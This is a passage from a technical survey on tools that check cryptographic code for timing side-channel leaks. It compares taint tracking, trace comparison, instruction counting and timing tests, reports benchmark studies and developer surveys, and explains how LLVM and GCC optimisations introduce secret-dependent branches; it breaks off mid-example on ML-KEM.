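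Even tests that run every instruction can miss a leak. Suppose a program looks up `table[buffer[i]]`, where `i` is public and the buffer holds a public header followed by a key. If `i` falls in the header, the lookup runs without a warning, although the same instruction would leak if `i` fell in the key. Tests therefore have to cover the paths that data takes as well as the paths through the code.

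This explains why specialists describe the method differently. Adjonyo and colleagues call TIMECOP unsound because it follows only one execution, while CRoCS, a research group that catalogues these tools, rates ctgrind "sound with restrictions". The argument above supports the CRoCS rating for the public input used in the test, provided the marks are correct, but Adjonyo and colleagues are right about the program as a whole.

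John R. (2024) asked on a Valgrind mailing list how much more effective taint tracking is than modern static analysers, which can follow all possible data flows for a dozen or more steps. A dozen steps is very little in cryptographic code. A taint tracker covers only one path, but it follows the secret for as long as the program runs.

### Declassified values and harmless warnings

The repaired comparison gives no warnings inside its loop, but Memcheck will warn when the login page branches on the answer. The tester therefore declassifies the answer. A clean run then covers only secrets that produce the same declassified values, as does a typing proof with declassifications.

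With a wrong guess, that still means every secret except the guess itself. The code that runs after a successful login needs a separate test. Rejection sampling draws random numbers until one is acceptable. *Tracking constant-time claims*, a mailing-list announcement about TIMECOP, says that implementers who use rejection sampling first have to add declassifications. If the first draw in a test is acceptable, the test never runs the code that handles a rejection, so it would miss a leak there.

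Many warnings need a person to interpret them. In NSS, Valgrind reported a branch on whether a message's authentication tag was valid. This branch was harmless because the program reveals the result anyway, and Valgrind gave no warnings inside the comparison function, which suggested that nothing else leaked. In BoringSSL's RSA code, a safety check tests whether a decrypted message is smaller than the modulus. It always is, so the branch always goes the same way, but Valgrind still warns because the message is secret.

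Coarse marking causes more false alarms. The private-key buffers of many signature schemes also contain public data, such as public seeds. Adjonyo and colleagues marked the whole buffer as secret, so TIMECOP reported branches that depended only on the public data.

Blinding is harder to judge. Before computing *g*^*k* with a secret nonce *k*, NSS replaces *k* with *k* + *qf*, where *q* is the order of *g* and *f* is random. This changes the exponent each time but not the result, because *g*^*q* = 1. Memcheck marks the new exponent because it was computed from *k*, and warns about the variable-time arithmetic that follows. Whether an observer could learn anything about *k* depends on how *f* is distributed, which the marks don't record. The NSS tester, who had experience with timing attacks, remained unsure about several reports.

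Valgrind can silence warnings from chosen parts of the code, and the NSS tester suggests doing this so that harmless reports don't hide new leaks. But in the single-run argument, silencing a branch has the same effect as declassifying its condition, so the run no longer covers secrets that would have sent the branch the other way.

### Comparing traces

A trace-comparison tool follows the definition of constant time more directly. It runs the program on several secrets with the public input fixed, records what the leakage model exposes, and checks whether the records match. It doesn't follow data through the program, so `secret ^ secret` causes no false alarm.

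Weiser, Zankl and colleagues (2018), in *DATA*, record the address of every instruction and of all the data it uses. One of their examples is an exponentiation that multiplies for every bit of the key. If the bit is 1, the program multiplies the result, and if it is 0, it multiplies a temporary variable that it never uses. The two cases involve the same amount of work. For the keys 4 and 7, which are 100 and 111 in binary, the traces look like this, where R is the address of the result and T that of the temporary variable:

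| Key | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | multiply R | multiply T | multiply T |
| 7 | multiply R | multiply R | multiply R |

The traces differ at the second and third bits, so the dummy multiplication leaks the key to anyone who can observe addresses.

If one run executes extra instructions, every later entry in its trace shifts, and a position-by-position comparison would report thousands of differences. DATA therefore realigns the traces. From the point where they diverge, it scans both, skipping any functions called on the way, until it finds an instruction that occurs in each, and resumes the comparison there. In the example, the traces realign at the start of the next loop iteration, and the tool reports one leak, at the branch on the key bit.

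Randomised programs produce different traces even when they leak nothing. DATA therefore runs the program many times with one fixed secret and many times with random secrets, then compares how often each address occurs. Suppose the program reads a 16-entry table, and the fixed secret always selects entry 11 while random secrets select all entries equally often. Kuiper's test compares the cumulative shares of accesses. Entries 1 to 10 receive 10/16 of the accesses in the random runs and none in the fixed runs, a gap of 10/16. Adding entry 11 raises the share to 11/16 in the random runs and to 1 in the fixed runs, a gap of 5/16 in the other direction. The test adds the largest gap in each direction, which gives 15/16, close to the maximum of 1. If the choice of entry were random and unrelated to the secret, both groups would have similar shares and the sum would be near zero. Weiser and colleagues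 set the threshold so that chance alone would exceed it once in 10,000 tests.

Their usual version of this test counts the accesses to each address and measures the length of each sequence, but ignores the order of accesses. It can therefore miss a leak when the secret affects only whether the program reads *A* before *B* or *B* before *A*. A fuller version can detect such leaks, but it needs many more runs.

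*MicroWalk* (Wichelmann and Eisenbarth, 2018) introduced a tool of the same name that compresses each trace into a 64-bit hash. The tool first replaces absolute addresses with positions inside each block of memory, since operating systems place blocks at random. It can also replace the output of the processor's random-number instruction with fixed values. A constant-time program should then give the same hash for every secret.

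If the hashes differ, Microwalk estimates the size of the leak as mutual information, the average number of bits that the trace reveals about the test input. With *N* equally likely test inputs, it is the average over all inputs *x* of

log₂(*N* / number of inputs with the same trace as *x*)

If all traces are the same, the score is 0. If 1,024 inputs give 1,024 different traces, the score is 10 bits, the maximum for that many inputs.

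A leak with a low score can still be serious. If the early-stopping comparison is run with a fixed guess and 1,024 random secrets, on average four of the secrets will match the guess in the first byte. If those four all stop at the second byte, the score is (1,020/1,024) × log₂(1,024/1,020) + (4/1,024) × log₂(1,024/4), or about 0.04 bits. But an attacker who can choose the guesses recovers the whole secret from this leak. Wichelmann and Eisenbarth recommend a worst-case measure for attackers who control the inputs. For a deterministic program, treating any score above zero as a violation is safer still.

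Finding the cause of a difference between traces takes more work than detecting it. *Microwalk-CI* (Wichelmann and Pätschke, 2022) gives the example of a program that calls a table lookup function once with a secret index, then calls it in a loop with the constant index 1, a secret number of times. The lookup itself leaks in the first call, but in the loop the leak comes from the loop condition. The paper's tool distinguishes the two cases by merging all the traces into a tree that splits wherever they diverge and listing at each node the traces that reach it. This takes time proportional to the length of the traces.

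Trace comparison takes longer for larger routines. On a desktop computer, Wichelmann and Eisenbarth analysed an implementation of the cipher Triple DES with 128 inputs in 12 seconds, but a DSA signature routine with 1,024 inputs took 29 minutes.

### Counting instructions

*DALC-CT* (Njungle, Kayang and colleagues, 2026) reduces each trace to 13 numbers, such as the counts of integer loads, vector additions and branches executed. If any number changes with the secret, the program fails the check. In the paper's password example, compiled without optimisation, the early-stopping comparison executed 242 loads and 13 branch or jump instructions when the password and the guess were both "secret". When the guess was "secure", it executed 153 loads and 9 branch or jump instructions. The repaired version executed 259 loads in both cases.

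Njungle and colleagues report that DALC-CT gave the right verdict on all 22 programs they tested. But instruction counts omit most of what the constant-time policy covers. A load counts as one load whatever address it reads, so a table lookup at a secret index doesn't change the counts. A branch on a secret also passes if its two arms contain the same mix of instructions. Njungle and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't capture cache effects, which are the reason the policy restricts addresses.

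The password example also varies the guess and keeps the password fixed. Varying the guess instead of the password makes no difference for this function, because a comparison treats its two arguments alike. But public inputs are generally allowed to affect the trace, so a program that loops over a variable-length guess would fail this test without leaking anything about the password.

### The odds of catching a leak with random secrets

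A trace comparison can detect a leak only if at least two of the chosen secrets produce different traces. For example, when the early-stopping comparison checks a fixed 16-byte guess against a random secret, it stops at the first byte with probability 255/256. With *n* random secrets, all the runs stop there with probability (255/256)^*n*, in which case their traces are identical.

| Random secrets | Chance of missing the leak |
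|---|---|
| 8 | 97% |
| 16 | 94% |
| 128 | 61% |
| 1,024 | 2% |

The tester would need 766 random secrets for a 95% chance of finding one of the best-known timing leaks there is.

Other leaks are much easier to catch. If a program looks up a table entry at a secret byte, two random secrets select different entries with probability 255/256, so two runs are nearly always enough. Ciphers also mix every part of the key into later calculations, so a difference has many chances to show up. Weiser and colleagues found that three traces or fewer were enough for symmetric ciphers (where both sides share one key), and ten or fewer for the asymmetric algorithms they tested. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) used Microwalk with 16 random secrets, which they say is the number Microwalk's developers recommend. That is sensible for ciphers, but a test with 16 random secrets would miss the leak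 in the password check 94% of the time.

Choosing the secrets deliberately works far better than adding random ones. Two runs expose the early-stopping comparison if one secret differs from the guess in the first byte and the other differs only in the last. DALC-CT gets part of this benefit by randomly changing user-supplied inputs. A changed copy of a matching password still matches in many places, so the loop stops at different points. None of the leaking test programs needed more than five runs.

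A program might do extra work only when the secret equals one particular 128-bit value. A billion random secrets would include that value with a probability of about 3 in 10^30, and small changes to an ordinary input wouldn't help find it. A taint tracker finds this leak on its first run, whatever the secret is, because the program branches on marked data when it checks for the special value.

The advantage disappears if the trigger is public. A function might use the safe comparison for every guess except those that begin with a certain 16 bytes. With an ordinary guess, the program takes the safe path, so taint tracking and trace comparison both correctly report nothing. A symbolic tool such as BINSEC/Rel could solve for the trigger, but only if the tester leaves the public input symbolic, which makes the search much larger.

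One leak can also hide another, as Geimer and Maurice note. If a program branches on a secret bit and one arm contains a table lookup at a secret index, comparing a run through each arm reveals only the branch. Detecting the lookup requires comparing two runs that take that arm with different indices, which is why DATA compares every pair of its recorded traces. A taint tracker needs only one run through that arm, but the run it checks may take the other one. Once the tracker has warned about the branch, the single-run argument no longer covers the path not taken.

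### Timing two classes of input

Taint trackers and trace comparison check a program against a leakage model, while timing tools measure how long it takes to run. *Dude, is my code constant time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2016) introduced dudect, a timing tool that fits in about 300 lines of C and needs no description of the processor. Its method comes from tests of whether a chip's power consumption reveals its secrets.

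The tester defines two classes of input. Usually one repeats a fixed value and the other draws a new random value each time, as Trail of Bits, a security company, explains in its guide to the tool. The program picks a class at random before each measurement, so that a slow spell on the machine affects both classes about equally. Welch's t-test then compares the two averages:

*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂)

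Here *m* is a class's mean time, *v* its variance (the square of the standard deviation) and *n* the number of measurements. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a difference that noise alone would produce.

In the early-stopping comparison, suppose the fixed secret matches the guess in every byte except the last, so the function compares all 16 bytes before returning "no". With a random secret, it nearly always stops after one byte. If each byte comparison takes two cycles, the mean times differ by 30 cycles. Suppose also that noise gives both classes of timings a standard deviation of 200 cycles.

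With 100 measurements per class, *t* = 30 / √(400 + 400), or about 1.1. Code without a leak would produce a value at least that far from zero in nearly 30% of tests, so this result is not evidence of a leak. With 10,000 per class, *t* = 30 / √(4 + 4), or about 10.6. Code without a leak would produce a value more than 4.5 from zero in only about seven tests in a million, so the leak is beyond reasonable doubt. In a real example from dudect's documentation, a comparison using C's `memcmp` function gave a *t* of 1,271 after 370,000 measurements.

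For a given timing difference and amount of noise, the expected *t* grows with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many. In the example, the expected *t* reaches 4.5 with 1,800 measurements per class. Detecting a leak of one cycle at the same threshold would take 1.6 million per class.

The choice of classes matters even more. If the fixed secret differs from the guess in the first byte, the comparison stops almost immediately in both classes, and runs in the random class compare on average only 1/255 of a byte more. The mean times then differ by less than a hundredth of a cycle, and the tester would need about 26 billion measurements per class to find the same leak.

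Adjonyo and colleagues faced this problem with signature schemes, whose keys have a complicated structure. They generated random keys and sorted them into two classes by a single bit from the beginning, middle or end of the expanded key. Where that bit was evenly balanced, their 210,000 measurements gave about 100,000 per class. With the noise in the example, that is enough to detect a difference of about four cycles. But a leak that depends only on bits independent of the chosen one affects both classes equally, so no number of measurements would reveal it.

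They also reduced noise, which mostly hides leaks, by running the programs directly on the hardware and reserving processor cores for the measurements. A biased setup, by contrast, can make safe code look leaky.

### Differences that the average hides

Two classes can have the same mean time and still be easy to tell apart. If one always takes 1,000 cycles and the other takes 900 or 1,100 equally often, the *t* statistic stays near zero however long the test runs, but an attacker who measures 900 cycles knows the run belongs to the second class.

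RTLF, the other timing tool that Adjonyo and colleagues used, compares quantiles instead. The fastest tenth of the runs take no longer than the 10% quantile, which in this example is 1,000 cycles for one class and 900 for the other. Quantiles are also less sensitive to rare interruptions. If the operating system interrupts one run in 10,000 for 100,000 cycles, the mean rises by 10 cycles but the median hardly moves. To test whether a gap between quantiles could be due to chance, RTLF uses a bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the recorded timings and measures how much the quantiles vary among them.

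Users of RTLF set the false-positive rate in advance. Adjonyo and colleagues chose 9%, so about one in eleven tests of leak-free code would report a leak. If someone tested three independent key bits at this rate and counted any reported leak as a failure, leak-free code would fail about 25% of the time. A lower rate reduces false positives but requires more measurements to find the same leaks.

A pass from either tool means that the tester found no difference between these two classes, on this machine, with this many measurements. An attacker may have more measurements, or may observe the cache instead of measuring time. CRoCS notes that dudect can't detect a secret-dependent branch whose two arms take equally long, because the tools measure only total time. When a test fails, neither tool shows which line is responsible.

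However, timing tools can find leaks that a leakage model omits. A division whose duration depends on a secret operand passes the basic Valgrind check and produces identical address traces, but it changes the running time. Adjonyo and colleagues therefore recommend timing tests as a "last line of defense", alongside tools that check the constant-time policy.

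## Comparisons of the tools and surveys of developers

The creators of a checking tool usually test it on programs they chose themselves. Two studies, from 2023 and 2025, instead ran several tools on the same cryptographic code. Neither is entirely neutral, since Sébastien Bardin, who co-created BINSEC/Rel, co-wrote both.

### The NIST signature candidates

In 2022 NIST, the US standards institute, asked for additional digital signature schemes that can resist quantum computers, and 14 reached the second round. Every submission must offer the same programming interface, so Adjonyo and colleagues could automate the testing. They covered 302 instances of 15 schemes, where an instance is a scheme with one choice of parameters, but they didn't run every tool on every instance. They tested only the signing function. They limited BINSEC/Rel2 to 30 minutes and the timing tools, dudect and RTLF,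 to 210,000 measurements.

The two tools that check the constant-time policy gave very different numbers of alerts:

| | TIMECOP | BINSEC/Rel2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts in the compiled code | 10,247 | 598 |
| Places in the source code that caused them | 191 | 25 |
| Alerts checked by hand | 76 | 24 |
| False alarms among those | 51 (67%) | 0 |

Adjonyo and colleagues reported 26 issues to the schemes' developers. TIMECOP had flagged 18 of them and BINSEC/Rel2 had flagged 16, including eight that both tools flagged. The developers fixed five, acknowledged ten without fixing them, and rejected nine as harmless. The HAWK team had not replied about the other two.

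All five fixes concerned memory accesses at secret addresses. Preon's code came with a version of AES that read a table at an index derived from the key. SNOVA and Mirath looked up products of secret numbers in a table, and LESS had two such accesses in a function that shuffled a secret list. Adjonyo and colleagues didn't investigate whether an attacker could recover a key from any of these accesses.

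The timing tools were little help in finding such leaks. On the 19 instances of LESS and Mirath, dudect reported no leaks and RTLF reported three. At the false-positive rate that Adjonyo and colleagues chose, chance alone would produce about five reports.

Most of the ten acknowledged issues also looked harmless to the developers. In SNOVA, for example, the leaking value is random and new for every signature. Five of the ten were multiplications with secret operands in MAYO, and its developers considered them unavoidable. Adjonyo and colleagues suggested using a logical "and" instead, but didn't know whether anyone could exploit the multiplications.

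### False alarms and harmless leaks

In the hand-checked sample, every one of TIMECOP's false alarms involved a value that was computed from a secret but could lead to only one outcome. A simplified example comes from the scheme RYDE:

```
acc = secret | 1
if acc == 0: rank = 0
else: rank = 1
```

The first line sets the lowest bit of `acc` to 1, so `acc` is never zero and the program always takes the second branch. TIMECOP warns anyway because `acc` is marked as secret. Adjonyo and colleagues first judged the original alert to be real, and RYDE's developers agreed, but BINSEC/Rel2's result showed that it was a false alarm.

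In another example, the code reduces a secret to a number from 0 to 255, adds 4,352, and runs a loop once for each binary digit of the result. Every number from 4,352 to 4,607 has 13 binary digits, so the loop always runs 13 times, which a solver can determine but a taint tracker can't.

BINSEC/Rel2 is designed to raise no false alarms. Adjonyo and colleagues checked its alerts because their replacements for the processor's AES instructions were not fully equivalent, which could have produced runs that could not happen on the real processor. The 24 alerts they checked covered nearly all the source locations that the tool flagged, but they are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 12% on other code.

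This precision reduced coverage. BINSEC/Rel2 didn't finish exploring any of the instances, so it couldn't give even a bounded proof for any of them. It either ran out of memory or stalled waiting for the solver, probably because cryptographic functions are designed to be hard to invert. In SNOVA, it found a leak in some instances but missed it in others that share the same source code, because larger parameters ended the analysis too early.

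TIMECOP ran each signing function to the end. In the sample, it found all 12 branch and address violations that BINSEC/Rel2 found, plus 13 in code that BINSEC/Rel2 never reached. BINSEC/Rel2's other alerts were about multiplications, which this version of TIMECOP didn't check. Adjonyo and colleagues recommend looking at BINSEC/Rel2's alerts first, then at TIMECOP's for the code that BINSEC/Rel2 didn't reach.

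Even a precise tool can report leaks that don't matter. In outline, the shuffling function in LESS works like this:

```
for each position i:
    repeat
        x = next secret random number
    until x < N
    swap permutation[i] and permutation[x]
```

The function breaks the policy in two ways. The `until` test is ordinary rejection sampling, which branches on a secret but reveals nothing useful. The swap reads memory at the secret address `x`, which reveals part of the permutation that the scheme must hide. Telling the two violations apart requires knowing what happens to `x` afterwards, which is why rejection sampling produces so many alerts that developers dismiss.

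Keys that mix secret and public data cause a different problem, because a tester who marks the whole key buffer as secret also marks the public data in it. Values later computed from the marked data can be public too. Both tools flagged code in CROSS that generates two matrices, although anyone can rebuild those matrices from the public key. BINSEC/Rel2's solver doesn't remove these warnings, because the values do depend on data that the tester labelled secret. Adjonyo and colleagues therefore ask designers to state, in the code and documentation, when each value stops being secret.

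### The 2023 benchmark

Researchers were still finding timing leaks in well-known libraries by hand long after the first detection tools appeared. *A Systematic Evaluation of Automated Tools for Side-Channel Vulnerabilities Detection* (Geimer, Vergnolle and colleagues, 2023) examines whether the tools could have found these leaks. The researchers classified 34 tools and tested five, including both versions of BINSEC/Rel. One of the five, Abacus, records a single run, replaces the secret with symbols, and tries random values to see whether a branch or address changes.

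The first test used 25 programs built from the libraries OpenSSL, MbedTLS and BearSSL, on a laptop with a limit of one hour per analysis. These four programs show the range of results:

| Program | BINSEC/Rel2 | Abacus | ctgrind | Microwalk-CI | dudect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES with lookup tables (BearSSL) | 36 violations, 0.1 s | 36, 3.7 s | 36, 0.2 s | 36, 1.4 s | Leak, 101 s |
| Constant-time AES (BearSSL) | Secure, 0.3 s | 0, 11 s | 0, 0.2 s | 0, 1.6 s | No leak in 1 hour |
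| EdDSA signature (OpenSSL) | Secure, 26 s | 0, 60 s | 0, 1 s | 8, 10 s | No leak in 1 hour |
| RSA decryption (MbedTLS) | 5, unfinished after 1 hour | Crashed after 37 min | 39, 1 s | 137, 14 min | No result in 1 hour |

The tools largely agreed on symmetric ciphers and disagreed on RSA. The violation counts aren't exactly comparable, partly because Microwalk-CI analysed 64-bit programs and the others 32-bit ones. The eight violations Microwalk-CI reported in the EdDSA program were probably spurious, since they came from start-up code that chooses between implementations. The tool dudect didn't complete a single batch of measurements for RSA in MbedTLS, because each measurement needed a new RSA key, which is slow to generate.

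Some disagreements had causes unrelated to the main analysis. OpenSSL's table-based AES breaks the policy, but dudect found no leak because the code loads its tables into the cache before using them. In OpenSSL's AES-GCM, ctgrind reported 70 violations in code that most machines never run. OpenSSL normally uses special processor instructions for this step, but Valgrind reports to programs that the processor lacks them, so OpenSSL fell back on an older method with lookup tables.

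Abacus found fewer leaks than its creators had reported. They had tested OpenSSL with its assembly code switched off. That code uses vector instructions, which process several numbers at once and which Abacus doesn't support.

For the second test, Geimer and colleagues took known vulnerabilities in four operations: signing and RSA key generation in OpenSSL, RSA key validation in MbedTLS, and decryption in Libgcrypt. They ran the tools first on each whole operation, as a developer who didn't know about the leak would, and then on seven vulnerable functions within those operations.

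| | BINSEC/Rel2 | Abacus | ctgrind | Microwalk-CI | dudect (can't locate leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operations with the known leak found, of 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 flagged |
| Vulnerable functions with the known leak found, of 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 flagged |

BINSEC/Rel2 reported two of the whole operations as secure, signing after 16 seconds and RSA key generation after 0.2 seconds. Both contained leaks that researchers had already exploited. The tool missed them because the testers had marked only the inputs as secret. The secret that leaks during signing is a random number the program generates, and key generation has no secret input. ctgrind reported no leaks for the same reason. Microwalk-CI found both leaks because it compares whole traces and doesn't need secrets to be marked.

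ctgrind's two misses among the functions were both calculations of a greatest common divisor. The one in MbedTLS calls a comparison function that branches on a secret and returns a different constant from each branch. A constant carries no mark, so the later branch on the returned value looks public. ctgrind did warn about the first branch, but a developer who read only that warning would underestimate the leak.

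BINSEC/Rel2 often got stuck while converting large numbers between formats, before it reached the vulnerable code. ctgrind found the known leak in the Libgcrypt operation, but it was one of 359 violations the tool reported.

BINSEC/Rel2 was new in 2023, but the 2025 results show that symbolic execution still doesn't reach the end of complicated schemes.

### What developers use

*They’re not that hard to mitigate* (Jancar, Fourné and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 44 developers of 27 open-source cryptographic libraries, including OpenSSL. All of them knew about timing attacks, but many prioritized other work because they expected protecting against them to take a lot of time.

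*Human Factors in Open Source Security* (Fourné, 2023) gives the full survey results. The team invited 201 of the most active contributors to 36 libraries. The 44 who gave valid answers had a median of ten years' experience. Of these, 33 (75%) had heard of at least one tool for checking constant-time code, 19 (43%) had tried one, and 17 (39%) used one. People who care about timing leaks were probably more likely to answer, so the true shares among library developers may be lower.

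ctgrind was by far the best known, with 27 developers who had heard of it and 17 who had tried it. For ct-verif, which proves constant time with a product program, the figures were 17 and three. Some developers checked code by hand instead. One recalled that "me, a glass of bourbon, and gdb were a good trio" (gdb is a debugger), but the manual analysis soon became tiresome.

Twenty-six developers said they hadn't tried a tool they knew about because they lacked time, the most common reason. Another 22 said they didn't need the tool, and 18 already used a different one. Eight objected that they couldn't tell the tool to ignore issues it had already reported, which matters when a single run produces hundreds. Smaller numbers complained that tools were unmaintained, hard to obtain or unable to handle their programming language.

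The survey also described what each kind of tool requires and guarantees, and asked developers how likely they were to use it. Of the 36 who answered for every kind, 21 said they were likely to use tools like ctgrind, 13 timing tests and five formal analysis. For formal analysis, 21 developers said they would like the guarantees but found it too much effort. Only nine said this about timing tests and five about tools like ctgrind.

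The libraries' actual practices were similar. Fourné reports that 27 of the 36 libraries ran automatic tests in public whenever someone changed the code, but only six included a constant-time test. The dissertation, which also contains a later study of the tools' usability, concludes that academic research tends to produce prototypes instead of software that people can maintain for years.

Uptake still appeared to be low in 2025. Organisers had publicly asked the NIST signature teams to submit their code to SUPERCOP, where TIMECOP would check it. According to Adjonyo and colleagues, only the CROSS team had done so.

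### The checks side by side

The running times below for symbolic execution, taint tracking and trace comparison come from the 2023 benchmark. All these checks except timing tests also miss anything their leakage model leaves out.

| Kind of check | What it can miss | False alarms | Cost | What a person has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information-flow types (Jasmin, HACL*) | Leaks through unjustified declassifications, and leaks that a compiler adds | Values computed from a secret that don't depend on it | Little computing time, but the code must be in a suitable language | Labels for inputs and outputs, and declassifications |
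| Relational proof (s2n-bignum) | Errors in the processor model or in the choice of secrets | None, but safe code fails until someone finds the proof | For one routine of 1,033 instructions, 330 lines on top of a 2,303-line correctness proof | Invariants, or the function *f* from public inputs to leakage |
| Relational symbolic execution (BINSEC/Rel2) | Code beyond the time or size limit, and unmarked secrets | 0 of 24 checked alerts | 0.1 s for simple ciphers, unfinished after an hour for RSA | Marks, a starting memory, and stand-ins for unsupported code |
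| Taint tracking (ctgrind, TIMECOP) | Code that the test doesn't run, unmarked secrets and, in basic versions, variable-time instructions | 51 of 76 checked alerts | Under 2 s per program | Marks and declassifications |
| Trace comparison (DATA, Microwalk) | Leaks that the chosen secrets don't trigger | Differences due to randomness or start-up code | 1 s to 14 min per program | A varied set of secrets, and control of random numbers |
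| Instruction counts (DALC-CT) | Secret addresses, and branches whose arms contain the same mix of instructions | Differences due to public inputs | Up to five runs for the leaking test programs | The function to test and its secret input |
| Timing tests (dudect, RTLF) | Small differences, and leaks unrelated to the chosen classes | Depends on the threshold, 9% per test for RTLF in the NIST study | Under a second to more than an hour | Two classes of secret, and a quiet machine |

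## Leaks found in deployed code: compilers, processors and specifications

The source code of a cryptographic library can follow the constant-time policy while the deployed program breaks it. Developers mostly write these libraries in C, and the usual compilers, GCC and Clang (part of the LLVM project), can introduce leaks. Processors can also take longer to operate on some numbers than on others, and some standards require programs to treat a secret differently depending on its length.

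### Eight libraries on six kinds of processor

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) studied how often compilers introduce leaks into real libraries. They chose eight libraries designed to resist timing attacks, including OpenSSL, BoringSSL, BearSSL and the verified HACL*. They compiled these with more than 20 versions of GCC and LLVM, at up to seven optimisation levels, for six processor families, including x86-64 (used in most PCs), RISC-V and MIPS. Some combinations failed to compile, which left 5,716 binaries.

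Their tool emulates the processor, runs a cryptographic function with different keys but the same random numbers, and compares the traces for differences in the branches taken and the addresses accessed. The researchers collected eight traces per function. They started 44,604 such experiments, of which 37,818 finished. Some functions, such as versions of AES with lookup tables, leak in the source code itself. The researchers kept a list of these and removed them from the results, so the remaining leaks should come from the compiler.

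Of the binaries tested, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4%) had a secret-dependent memory access. The leaks appeared on all six processor families and in five of the eight libraries: BearSSL, BoringSSL, Botan, HACL* and Libsodium. RISC-V, MIPS and 32-bit x86 had the most affected binaries, perhaps because developers pay more attention to common processors. Newer compilers tended to do worse, and leaks jumped with LLVM 12, which began to simplify mask arithmetic more aggressively.

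These percentages describe the builds in the experiment, not the software in use, much of which runs on processors where the leaks were rarer. The total of 13,341 flagged issues includes many copies of the same fault. In Botan's Curve25519 code on MIPS, the same issues came up more than 100 times in every experiment. The experiment could also miss leaks, because eight keys are too few to trigger rare ones and fixing the random numbers hides any leak of a signature's secret nonce. Schneider and colleagues checked many reports by hand and found no false alarms, but they didn't assess whether an attacker could use any of the leaks.

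### How LLVM undoes a mask

The HACL* result is the most striking, because that library's types rule out such leaks in the source code. One of the functions that leaked after compilation copies either `x` or `y` into `r`, depending on a secret condition. For a single word, it works like this:

```
mask = all 1 bits if cond != 0, otherwise all 0 bits
r[0] = (y[0] & mask) | (x[0] & ~mask)
```

This is the bitmask select from the first section. LLVM compiles it in three stages.

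1. Clang translates the C code into LLVM's intermediate representation, a language between C and machine code that is much the same for every processor.
2. LLVM runs a series of optimisation passes over it. One of them, InstCombine, simplifies arithmetic. It recognises that the formula picks one of two values and replaces the masks with a single instruction, `r[0] = select(cond, y[0], x[0])`.
3. The back end, which generates code for a particular processor, works out how to carry out the `select`.

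Nothing has leaked by the end of the second stage. On x86-64, the back end often keeps the machine code safe by using a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value or leaves it alone without branching. But on RISC-V and 32-bit x86, LLVM versions 13 to 15 produced branches on the secret condition at every optimisation level except the lowest.

On 32-bit Arm, LLVM 15 did something subtler when asked to keep the program small:

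```
if cond != 0, replace the address of x with the address of y   (conditional move)
load the word at that address
store it in r
```

The source code reads both `x` and `y`, but the compiled program reads only one of them. Anyone who can observe which address it reads learns the condition, even though there is no branch. A tool that only counts instructions, such as DALC-CT, would miss this leak.

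Schneider and colleagues found the same fault on common processors, x86-64 and 64-bit Arm, in BearSSL's modular exponentiation. LLVM used conditional moves there, but to choose an address instead of a value.

Compilers also skip arithmetic that would have no effect. Botan's AES-GCM code computes `(H0 >> 1) ^ carry`, where `carry` is either zero or a fixed constant, depending on a secret bit. Exclusive or with zero changes nothing, so LLVM 15 for RISC-V tests the bit and jumps over the operation when it is zero. The researchers call this misguided even as an optimisation, because the operation is so fast that skipping it takes longer than doing it. GCC added a similar shortcut to Botan's 128-bit addition on MIPS and 32-bit x86, even with optimisation turned off.

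Programmers can't easily avoid the dangerous patterns. Many libraries copy one implementation of the Poly1305 authentication code, which uses masks, and no compiler in the study added a leak to it. But when Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to code that used masks, such as moving the mask calculation into its own function, compilers added leaks. The researchers found no way to tell from the source code alone whether a pattern was safe.

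### Switching off the responsible passes

Geimer and Maurice wanted to identify the compiler passes that introduce leaks. They compiled the same functions with an old and a new version of each compiler (LLVM 12 and 18, GCC 9 and 13), ran Microwalk on the results, and matched every reported leak to its line of source code. If a line leaks only in the newer build, the compiler must have introduced the leak.

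One such leak was in BearSSL's RSA code, in a table lookup with a secret index. The code reads the whole table and uses a mask to keep only the entry it needs:

```
for each table entry u:
    mask = all 1 bits if u == index, otherwise all 0 bits
    for each word v of the entry:
        result[v] = result[v] | (mask & table[u][v])
```

InstCombine again replaces the mask with a `select`. Three later passes can then turn the `select` into a branch, and if one of them is disabled, the next one does it instead.

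- **Loop unswitching.** The test `u == index` has the same outcome throughout the inner loop, so LLVM moves it outside and makes two copies of the loop, one for each outcome. The copy for a mismatch does nothing, so LLVM deletes it. The program now skips the inner loop for every entry except the secret one.
- **Vectorisation.** If unswitching is off, LLVM rewrites the loop to process four words at a time. The x86 processors have no conditional move for groups of words, and the back end uses a branch instead.
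- **Conditional-move conversion.** If vectorisation is off too, the back end first produces a conditional move. It then replaces this with a branch, because a branch may save a read from memory.

Clang produced constant-time code only with all three disabled. In very similar elliptic-curve code in BearSSL, vectorisation had the opposite effect. LLVM had already unrolled the loop, and vectorising it happened to restore the original mask arithmetic.

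GCC rarely recognises mask arithmetic, so it added fewer leaks. Its weak point is C's conditional expression `a ? b : c`, which it first treats as a branch and usually converts to branch-free code later. Passes that rearrange branches before then can prevent the conversion.

Geimer and Maurice therefore recommend compiler flags that turn off three optimisations in each compiler. Some of the LLVM flags are undocumented. In their benchmark, the flags removed every leak that the compilers had added to constant-time source code. The average loss of speed was small:

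| Compiler | BearSSL | MbedTLS |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM 18, with all three optimisations off | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| LLVM 18, with vectorisation left on | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GCC 13 | 0.4% | 1.1% |

Leaving vectorisation on saves time in BearSSL but leaves the RSA leak in place. Geimer and Maurice call the overhead negligible, but it varied widely between operations. With all three optimisations off, the standard deviation for BearSSL was 8.2 percentage points, so some functions may slow down much more than the average. The experiments covered only x86-64 and a small set of programs, and a future compiler version could add a pass that these flags don't control.

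### Clangover and a constant-time select for LLVM

Conditional-move conversion also caused Clangover, a vulnerability that Antoon Purnal found in 2024 in the reference implementation of ML-KEM. The two parties in ML-KEM derive their shared key from a random 256-bit message. One function turns each bit of this message into a number, either 0 or 1,665:

```
mask = 0 - (bit j of msg[i])
r[8*i + j] = mask & 1665
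```

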